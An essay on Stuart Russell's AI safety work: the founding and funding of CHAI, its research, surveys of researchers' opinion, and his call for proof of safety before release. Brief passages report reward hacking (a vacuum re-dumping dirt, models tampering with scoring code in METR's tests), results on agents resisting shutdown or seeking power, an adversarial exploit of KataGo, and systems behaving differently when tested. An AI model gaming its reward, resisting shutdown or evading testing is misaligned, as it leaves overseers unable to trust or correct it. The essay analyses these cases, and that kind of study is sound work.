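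Russell's own concern falls mainly under validity. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. The agenda uses an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. The designers should have required a clean floor instead, because a robot that can empty its own container will increase its total by repeatedly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

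Russell and his co-authors add that nobody can verify ψ itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. Yet they define a robust system as one whose benefits "are guaranteed". Russell had therefore described the main obstacle to proving that a system is beneficial before the Center for Human-Compatible AI existed.

### Elon Musk's grants

Within days of the letter, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research of this kind. About 300 research groups applied for the first grants, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. The applications are better evidence of interest than the signatures because writing a proposal takes more effort, but researchers also apply for grants when they care little about the funder's goals.

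Russell received about $340,000. When he launched his center a year later, he told the institute that the research it had paid for was producing "surprising new ideas" about how to design safe AI. Conn (2016) quoted him in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* and gave the first paper on what Russell now calls assistance games as an example. In his slides, Russell had proposed an early version of the idea, which was to look for a reward function, shared among several agents, whose Nash equilibria would be best for people. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.) The machine would start with a broad prior over what people want, and its aversion to risk would make it explore cautiously.

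### Founding the center

Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's *News* page. Russell led it, with seven other investigators at three universities.

| Investigator | University in 2016 | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robot learning |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Interaction between people and robots |
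| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Reasoning and planning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Reasoning about knowledge, game theory |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Game theory and markets |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

All of them had made their names outside AI safety. Abbeel had worked on the aerobatic helicopter, and Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel.

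Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Daniel Dewey, one of Russell's co-authors on the research agenda, was by then working there on AI risk, so the funder already knew Russell's plans well.

Open Philanthropy listed four topics the center might work on. One was learning values by inverse reinforcement learning from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video. Another was how to define an objective in terms that are themselves only partly defined, such as "health" or "death". The third was the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited time to think. The last was more philosophical and included trade-offs between people and whether values remain stable in the long run.

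The funder gave the money more to build a field than to advance any of these topics. It expected a well-funded center at a major university to attract researchers to AI safety, give those already interested more time to work on it, and help make the subject part of ordinary machine learning. Its research into how philanthropists built other fields had found that they very often funded new academic centers. It also wanted to support Russell himself, who seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior academic that it knew of, though it did not argue that his technical approach was right.

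### The budget and the funder's forecast

Russell estimated that the center, if fully funded, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Besides the money from the Future of Life Institute, he had about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had already committed most of this or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. CHAI later described its main support as gifts from donors, so the application presumably failed.

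When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the result.

The part about reputation probably came true. By August 2018 CHAI's researchers had published at several of the most selective conferences in AI, and one former student, Dorsa Sadigh, had become a professor at Stanford. The part about spending is more doubtful. Spread evenly, the grant came to $1.11 million a year, and the Leverhulme money would have added $150,000. To reach $2 million, the center needed another $740,000 a year or had to spend more of the grant early. The center was also still small. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, it gained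 an assistant director in October 2017 and its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018. Since both parts had to be true, the forecast more likely failed than succeeded, but checking this would require the center's accounts.

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The large increase came in January 2021, when it renewed its main grant, this time for five years and $11,955,246, a figure that Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* updated in 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, enough to pass the $2 million mark without any other donor but well below the $7 million Russell had hoped for.

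CHAI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, had given it more than $17.1 million by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000.

### What the center published

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, picked out the main work of its first four years, leaving out the groups at Cornell and Michigan. Besides *Human Compatible*, the revised textbook and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, he listed 20 papers, which fall roughly into these groups:

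| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Assistance games, obedience and the off switch | 5 |
| Treating a designer's reward as evidence | 2 |
| Realistic models of people, and errors in such models | 7 |
| Other work on learning preferences | 2 |
| Several people or several AI systems | 2 |
| Weaknesses of reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Survey of existential risks from AI | 1 |

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deals with the omitted variables that Russell had warned about in 2014. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. An ordinary robot gives lava no weight and takes a shortcut across it. The robot in the paper assumes that the reward works well in the places the designer had in mind. None of those contained lava, so the robot treats the value of lava as unknown. If the shortcut is worth 2 and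 the robot considers a penalty of 0 or 10 for crossing lava equally likely, the shortcut's expected value is 2 − 5 = −3, and the robot goes round. This works only if the robot can recognise lava as something new.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, shows that a robot can learn something about people's preferences before it has seen anyone act. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, so they presumably want it intact.

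Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell extended Harsanyi's theorem to people who disagree about facts as well as about what they want. Suppose a machine serves Ann and Bob and starts by giving their wishes equal weight. Ann thinks some event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. If it happens, the optimal arrangement is for Ann's wishes to count twice as much as Bob's from then on. Both would agree to this in advance, since each expects to be the better forecaster. It is less clear that a machine should keep reducing the weight it gives to people whose beliefs turn out to be wrong, and the only justification the theorem provides is their initial consent.

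Russell also conceded in 2020 that a machine with a wrong prior could still resist being switched off, much as Carey had argued three years earlier.

CHAI's later work was more varied. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted 54 papers between July 2020 and December 2021. One of them, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Alex Turner and colleagues, put the argument about instrumental goals into mathematical form. In a simple case, an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and then choose among three other final states. If the rewards of all four outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice three times out of four. The result supports Russell's diagnosis, but it is about optimal behaviour under random rewards, and Turner later argued that trained networks need not pursue their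 reward.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is another of the 54. It introduced a test of knowledge in 57 subjects that companies routinely used for several years to compare their language models. One of the center's best-known products was therefore used to measure the progress of systems that have little to do with Russell's alternative.

The following year Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding it, a threat KataGo failed to detect. An amateur player learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, saw this as a reason to want proofs, since a system that appears to work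 may still fail badly in situations nobody has tested. The experiment supports that conclusion well, but it does not show that anyone can produce such proofs for a large neural network.

### Graduates, interns and workshops

The center may have had more influence through the people it trained. CHAI's *Our People* page lists 15 former doctoral students among its alumni, and gives these employers, a few of which are out of date:

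| Type of employer | Number | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
| Large AI companies | 5 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| AI safety non-profits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
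| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Gleave founded FAR AI, a research organisation, and Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university after giving a job talk about misaligned AI and the new model. This was a change from six years earlier, when Russell had told GiveWell that the subject did not seem serious to his colleagues.

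It is harder to say how many of them would have worked on AI safety anyway. Shah came to CHAI in the fourth year of his doctorate because he was already convinced safety mattered, but Fernández Fisac became interested after taking a course Russell taught in 2016. Russell's estimates of the center's influence are generous. He classed 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had published since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, and one of his examples is about using self-driving cars to reduce traffic jams.

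The companies also recruited from the faculty. In early 2024 Dragan, a co-author of both founding papers on assistance games, went to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while keeping her post at Berkeley. This put one of the main contributors to Russell's approach in charge of safety research at a leading developer, but she now had to spend much of her time on language models.

CHAI has taken interns since 2017. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, was one of the first. Andrew Garber's internship project was about machines that see more than the people they assist, which is the subject of the partially observable off-switch game.

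The annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. About 250 people received invitations to the tenth workshop, in June 2026. A little over half of those at the 2020 workshop reported that it had led them to make significant changes to their work, but the true figure may be lower because they were an invited group judging their own behaviour.

In October 2022 the center held its first government-funded workshop, a weekend meeting of 51 people on provably safe and beneficial AI, funded by the National Science Foundation. Russell had predicted in 2014 that the government would be slow to fund this kind of research.

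### How much of the work stayed with assistance games

Most of the papers Russell highlighted in 2020 were about assistance games or learning what people want. The share has since fallen, although no single measure covers the whole period. Only three of the titles in his list for 2020–21 mention assistance. In 2023 he named assistance games as one of five research areas, alongside recommender systems, attacks on deep learning, cooperation between agents, and AI's effects on society. CHAI invited posters on 15 topics for its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). "Provably beneficial AI" was still listed first, and assistance games shared a topic with human-AI collaboration.

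Part of the fall may come from the measures used, since a list of highlights will give more weight to a center's founding idea than a full list of papers does. But the current students' interests also suggest a decline. In September 2026 CHAI listed 20 doctoral students, and only three mentioned assistance games in describing their interests. Others worked on interpretability, reinforcement learning theory or the behaviour of language models.

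Some of this was bound to happen, because professors and students choose their own problems and Open Philanthropy had funded a field rather than one theory. Students could also test language models immediately, while assistance games remained too hard to solve beyond small examples until AssistanceZero in 2025. Some of the newer projects pursue the same aim by other means. Benjamin Plaut, a postdoc working with Russell, has supervised research on learning in settings where mistakes are irreversible, and one intern has been testing whether language-model agents hand over control when they are about to fail.

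Work on assistance games has continued on a smaller scale, and some of the strongest results are recent. Russell's group produced both AssistanceZero and the 2026 learning algorithms with proven guarantees, and Fernández Fisac has carried on the research at Princeton.

The center still had ten faculty members in September 2026, but Halpern was no longer among them. Two of the newer members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, mainly use large datasets to study health, inequality and human behaviour. According to his FAR AI profile, *Mark Nitzberg*, the executive director has also been interim head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. CHAI's *About* page lists Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and a University of California technology institute as sponsors. It gives no amounts, and the latest progress report on the center's website ends in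 May 2023, so its present budget is not public. The five-year grant from 2021 ended around the beginning of 2026.

In 2020 Russell wrote that AI researchers were unlikely to give up the standard model until they saw convincing evidence that the new model could replace it in practice. He suggested gathering that evidence in recommender systems, digital assistants, household robots and financial advice, perhaps together with companies. CHAI has studied recommender systems at length, but its most advanced assistance-game program so far builds houses in Minecraft.

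## How far his standing changed academic opinion

Open Philanthropy funded Russell's center partly because it hoped such a senior academic would help make the risks of AI an ordinary subject of research. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers came to take his argument about misspecified objectives more seriously, but it is much less clear how much of this change was due to him.

Russell's standing could have mattered in three ways:

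- As access, it could bring him money, students, space in journals and meetings with officials.
- As permission, it could let other researchers voice the same concern without looking foolish.
- As evidence, it could give people who can't judge the argument themselves a reason to take it more seriously.

### Access, permission and evidence

Access is the easiest effect of Russell's standing to document. MIRI had been making a similar case for years without any university building a research center around it, while Russell had a center less than two years after his Edge essay. In 2024 he co-wrote an article on extreme AI risks for *Science* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. He had also spent decades on the relevant mathematics, so prestige was not his only advantage over MIRI. A grant or an article gives a researcher a chance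 to persuade people, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

There is less evidence about whether Russell's standing made it easier for other AI researchers to speak up. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Turing in 1951, but notes that academics wrote little about it for many years. In November 2014 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, posted Russell's Edge essay on LessWrong, a forum where people had long discussed the danger. Readers there noted that a mainstream figure now held views close to their own. But they already agreed with him, so their reaction doesn't show that he had this effect on AI researchers. Hadfield-Menell got a faculty job after a talk on misaligned AI, which is better evidence, but it is only one case.

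Russell's name was most useful as evidence against the claim that nobody who understood AI was worried. In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. It quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that the dystopian view confuses intelligence with autonomy. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied the same month with a list of worried AI researchers that had Russell at the top.

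One worried expert disproves the claim that no experts are worried, but is weak evidence that the danger is real. Suppose the danger is not serious, but each of 100 leading researchers has an independent 2% chance of becoming convinced that it is. The chance that at least one becomes convinced is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone looking for a worried expert will therefore probably find one whether or not the danger is serious.

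Russell's concern deserves some weight because it is about agents that pursue objectives, which he had studied for most of his career. But he also published his reasoning, so readers who can follow it have less need to rely on his reputation. His reputation is even less useful for judging when superhuman AI will arrive, since knowing how a technology works doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress.

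### Etzioni's survey of leading researchers

Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by asking them. In 2016 he surveyed the Fellows of the AAAI, researchers whom the society has honoured for their contributions to AI. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought people would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by a research group that studies forecasts about AI, gives the answers of the 80 Fellows who replied, 41% of those he asked:

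| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He combined the last two groups and wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

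Russell was one of those experts. He had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted him among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had asked the experts only about timing, not about whether superintelligence was a threat. They noted that he could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They added that, by his logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

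Dafoe and Russell were right that the survey did not support Etzioni's conclusion, but their own evidence about expert opinion was thin. They relied on Bostrom and Müller's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents included some of the 100 most cited researchers in AI. More than half of these gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. But "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction, and only 29 of the 100 replied. Bostrom and Müller had warned in their invitation that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered. They also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have put off researchers who disliked the subject.

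Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He agreed that scientists should base statements about risk on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Russell held much the same view of the danger, but the Fellow insulted Bostrom, a philosopher. This fits the idea that a senior computer scientist could express such views with less backlash, although Bostrom was also the more obvious target because he had written the book.

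### Reviews of *Human Compatible*

Some readers valued Russell's book, published in October 2019, largely because he had written it. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Alexander called it "a crystallized proof" that leading scientists now considered AI safety a subject worth a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had earlier served the same purpose, but Alexander thought Russell's book served it better because Russell was an expert in AI.

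An appeal to expert opinion can be met with other experts who disagree. IEEE Spectrum titled its extract from the book *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, acknowledging that many of Russell's peers disagreed with him. He addressed their arguments one by one and did not claim that they were in a minority.

Two of the most prominent reactions were hostile. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for Nature and doubted that machines would ever become a second intelligent species. Russell imagines people telling a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and the machine suffocating everyone by using up the oxygen in the air to do it. Leslie saw no intelligence in such a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in the New York Times that general intelligence can't exist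 without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would restrain the machine. She also doubted that a machine could be as flexible as a human mind and still keep the speed and precision of a computer.

Russell and Mitchell disagree partly about the meaning of "intelligent". If only a machine with good judgement counts as intelligent, Russell can call his machine "capable" instead, and the people in his example still suffocate. But Mitchell also made a factual claim, that a machine will not become very capable without acquiring something like human judgement. Language models provide some support for this, because they learned a great deal of common sense from the same text that gave them their other abilities. However, models with plenty of common sense still tampered with the code scoring their work in METR's tests, which shows the limits of her claim.

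Russell's standing probably helped get his book reviewed in Nature, but it did not make the review any kinder. Mitchell was also a well-known AI researcher, so a reader who wanted to defer to an expert would have had to choose between her and Russell.

### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

The best evidence on researchers' opinions comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has surveyed authors at the main machine learning conferences several times with nearly the same questions. Some respondents read a passage from Russell's 2014 essay. Russell begins it by saying that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality ...". He then sets out his points about misspecified objectives, instrumental goals and omitted variables, and ends with the story of King Midas. These respondents were asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem,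 how valuable it was to work on now, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave of the expert survey. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares all three.

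| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they answered | May–June | June–August | October |
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Replies to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 46% for these three answers together |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
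| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The share who chose one of the top two answers on importance rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 54% in 2023. Grace and her colleagues gave each person only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than took the survey. A similar question on safety research had 167, 263 and 1,329 answers in the three waves. If this question had about as many, chance would very rarely produce a rise of 19 points but could easily produce the later fall of 4. The drop from 21% to 13% in the share choosing the strongest answer is harder to explain by chance.

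The published table for 2016 gives the fourth answer as "an important problem", while in the later waves it is "a very important problem". If the option shown to respondents also changed, they would probably have been less likely to choose it in 2022, so the true rise would be larger than the reported one.

Researchers were less convinced that the problem needed work yet. In 2016 only 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. By 2022 the share had risen to 27%, but 40% still thought it less valuable. A researcher can agree that Russell has found a serious difficulty and still prefer to wait until machines are capable enough for it to matter, which is close to what LeCun argued.

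Low response rates may mean that worried people were more likely to reply. Grace's 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitations did not mention risk, and in 2023 the team offered people $50 to take part. About 95% of those who started that survey finished it, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of superhuman machines.

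People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 9% for those who had thought about it a lot. Thinking about the danger could make people more worried, or worried people could think about it more. The respondents who agreed to be named include Bart Selman and Dan Hendrycks, who both have ties to CHAI, but also Blake Richards, a critic of the extinction argument.

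Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder, also paid for much of this survey work. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find and that her team therefore has little reason to please anyone. The questions and anonymised answers are public.

The surveys are a better guide to what researchers think than to what will happen. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take before machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the combined answer was 17. They asked others how likely this was by certain dates, and those answers implied 34 years.

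Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024, but AI Impacts' blog had not posted the results by May 2026. In a newer panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimate how likely particular disasters are, so it doesn't add to the earlier results on Russell's argument.

### Present harms and extinction

Some critics accept that Russell's standing changed the conversation but think it changed for the worse. In June 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema the same year that a rogue AI was extremely unlikely to cause human extinction and would face many physical obstacles. They thought researchers could reduce any such risk by working on tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority. They granted that talk of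 rogue machines draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, but feared that such an emotive subject might backfire.

Russell answers that present and future harms often have the same cause. He says social media feeds that maximise clicks result from the same mistake he fears in superhuman machines, and he has campaigned against autonomous weapons, which don't require superintelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who says he ignores the present. His argument applies less well to harms such as propaganda, where the machine does what its owner wants, and it doesn't settle how to divide money and attention between present and future harms.

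Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who have both held senior posts at CSER, reply to the critics by recalling the iceberg that sank the Titanic and the frozen O-rings that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In both cases, people wrongly dismissed warnings, with disastrous results. These examples support taking a warning seriously, but picking only disasters leaves out the warnings that came to nothing.

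There is little sign that concern about extinction crowded out researchers' other worries. If it had, they should have become less interested in present harms as they warmed to Russell's argument. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked 1,345 researchers about eleven possible dangers over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian control and worsening inequality followed, each above 70%. A machine with the wrong goals was not among the top five. Concern about extinction could still crowd out other worries in newspapers or government budgets, where space and money are more limited than in a questionnaire.

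### Other explanations for the change

Russell was only one of several people and events that could have changed researchers' minds. The rise came between the summers of 2016 and 2022, so their dates help narrow the list.

| Possible cause | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Before the first wave |
| AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Before the first wave |
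| *Human Compatible* and the new edition of the textbook | 2019–2020 | Between the first and second waves |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | After the second wave |
| Public warnings by Hinton and Bengio | Spring 2023 | After the second wave |

ChatGPT and the warnings by Hinton and Bengio came too late to explain the rise. Even after both, support for Russell's argument that misspecified objectives are an important problem was no higher in October 2023 than in 2022. ChatGPT probably did affect forecasts. Researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, after shifting by only one year over the previous six.

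Hinton and Bengio had more visible effects outside the field. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes their statements as part of a wave of attention that also included a Time cover and the British prime minister's warning of "existential risk". Bengio's example also suggests a limit to Russell's influence. Bengio had taken part in Russell's argument with LeCun in 2019, so he had known the arguments for concern for about four years before he began to warn the public himself.

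*Superintelligence* and AlphaGo are harder to rule out as causes. Both came before the first wave and could have had a delayed effect, and nobody had put Russell's passage to researchers before 2014. Dafoe and Russell themselves attributed the impact of Bostrom's book to its clear explanation of the danger. But Bostrom also emphasized an intelligence explosion, and support for that idea barely changed. In 2016, 51% of respondents thought the argument for one had at least an even chance of being broadly correct, compared with 54% in 2022. If the book had caused the shift, both arguments would probably have gained support. The comparison is rough, since one question is about truth and the other about importance, but it suggests that something made misspecified objectives in particular seem more serious.

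Either Russell or ordinary research may have caused that change. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented wrong objectives as an engineering problem that researchers could study in existing systems. As reinforcement learning spread, more researchers would have seen programs earn high rewards in ways nobody intended. A general loss of optimism may also have contributed. Between 2016 and 2022 the median probability of an extremely good outcome from advanced AI fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%.

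It is also possible that few people changed their minds. The two conferences had roughly five times as many authors in 2021 as in 2015, and respondents in 2023 had typically worked in their area for only five years, so many of those who answered in 2022 must have entered the field after the first survey. These newcomers may have arrived with different views, perhaps formed in courses that used Russell's textbook.

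Researchers can agree that AI's risks deserve concern without having studied Russell's argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea that machines with different objectives will pursue the same instrumental goals. That idea is one of the main steps in the argument of Russell's essay, published ten years before the survey. Some respondents may have known the idea without the term.

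Grace's question introduces the passage as Russell's, so the answers can't be used to separate the effect of his reasoning from that of his reputation. A simple experiment could do this by randomly assigning researchers to read the same passage with Russell's name, the name of someone outside academia, or no name. If his reputation matters, those who see his name should rate the problem as more important than the others do. AI Impacts has already tried out arguments for AI risk on about 500 people in an informal survey, so such a trial would not be difficult to run.

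Existing survey data may show whether individual researchers changed their minds. In 2022 AI Impacts asked everyone who had completed the 2016 survey the same questions again. If their answers changed as much as those of the field as a whole, persuasion or experience would explain most of the rise, whereas if their answers hardly changed, most of it would be due to newcomers. A study of the newcomers could then test the textbook's influence, since universities adopted the fourth edition at different times. If the textbook had an effect, students who learned from the fourth edition should take misspecified objectives more seriously than students who took the same course a year earlier with the third.

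## Proof of safety as a condition for release

By 2023 more AI researchers agreed with Russell that misspecified objectives were a serious problem, but nothing obliged AI companies to act on it. In his 2014 Edge essay he had observed that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and had asked researchers to change their own goals instead. In 2023 he began asking governments to stop companies from releasing AI systems they had not shown to be safe.

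The two positions are compatible in theory, since a rule about what companies may release doesn't restrict basic research. Russell never objected to law in principle, and by 2014 he hoped for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But he told GiveWell that year that he doubted regulation would keep up with AI, and in 2023 he proposed a federal regulatory agency meant to keep up with it.

### From the pause letter to the Senate

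In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Russell joined more than 1,000 people in calling for a six-month pause so that safety rules could catch up, as described in the World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development*. In a letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and governments to step in if the companies refused. The leading companies did not agree to a pause.

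That July, Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). CHAI published his written evidence as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He asked Congress to license AI providers, to register their systems and possibly their largest training runs, and to create an agency that could write rules without waiting for new legislation. He argued that a single law would not be enough, because the European Union had to add a new section to its AI Act when large language models appeared during drafting. He also wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a machine.

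By then Russell was working with five international bodies on AI policy, including the OECD and UNESCO. He has since become president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which CHAI's executive director has run on an interim basis. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, a few days before governments met there for the AI Action Summit, and its second there in February 2026.

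In late 2025 Russell signed another letter, against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least equal to people in every relevant ability. He told Luisa Bomke in an interview for Handelsblatt (2026) that the signatories meant that nobody should have AGI until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts, and that they had not meant to demand a ban. That condition goes further than the principle he gave the Senate, because it restricts what companies may build as well as what they may release.

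### Who has to prove what

Under that principle, a developer must show that its system meets stated safety criteria before anyone may sell or deploy it. "If that's not possible, so be it," Russell wrote. He noted that governments already apply this principle to nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches were subject to far more regulations than AI.

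The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. If a regulator has to prove the product dangerous, companies can keep selling it while the question is open, but they can't if they have to prove it safe first. Russell told CNN (2023) that it was impossible to tell whether language models were safe, because nobody knew whether they reasoned or had learned goals of their own.

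The principle also makes developers pay for the evidence. Russell told the senators that "no government agency is going to be able to match the resources" that companies put into AI, FedScoop (2023) reported. An agency that checks evidence needs less money than one that produces it, though it still needs staff who can recognise a bad argument.

Russell's comparisons with aircraft and drugs call for different kinds of evidence. An aircraft maker can explain why the wings stay on. A drug company often can't fully explain why its drug works, but regulators approve it if it does well in trials. So a lack of full understanding doesn't by itself rule out certifying an AI system. But drug trials are informative because later patients resemble those in the trial, and because the drug acts the same way whether or not doctors are watching. A capable AI system may face different conditions after release,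 or behave differently when it is being tested. Regulators can also withdraw a bad drug, whereas Russell is worried about harm that nobody can reverse.

### One in 100 million a year

In September 2026 Russell argued in The Guardian that an acceptable risk of losing control of superintelligent systems would be about one in 100 million a year, according to a summary by InternetUA. He contrasted this with the estimates of one in ten or one in five that some AI executives have given.

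Nuclear regulators work with limits of the same type. These are the guidelines that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for reactors, beside Russell's figure:

| Event | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|
| Serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 for each reactor |
| Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 for each reactor |
| Loss of control of superintelligent AI (Russell) | 1 in 100 million |

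Russell's limit is a thousand times stricter than the one for a large release, but less extreme than it looks. If losing control killed all 8 billion people, a chance of one in 100 million a year would still mean an average of 80 deaths a year. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born would want a lower limit. In January he had told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level for extinction was probably zero. The later figure is an improvement because no developer could demonstrate that any technology carries zero risk.

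Russell's limit is annual, but the executives' estimates are for total risk. A total risk of one in ten, spread evenly over twenty years, is about 0.5% a year, or roughly 500,000 times his limit. His case also does not depend on expecting AGI soon. In the same interview, he gave only a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before investors lost patience and the AI bubble burst. If the risk of extinction after such breakthroughs is 10%, the lowest estimate he attributed to the companies, the combined risk is still 2.5%.

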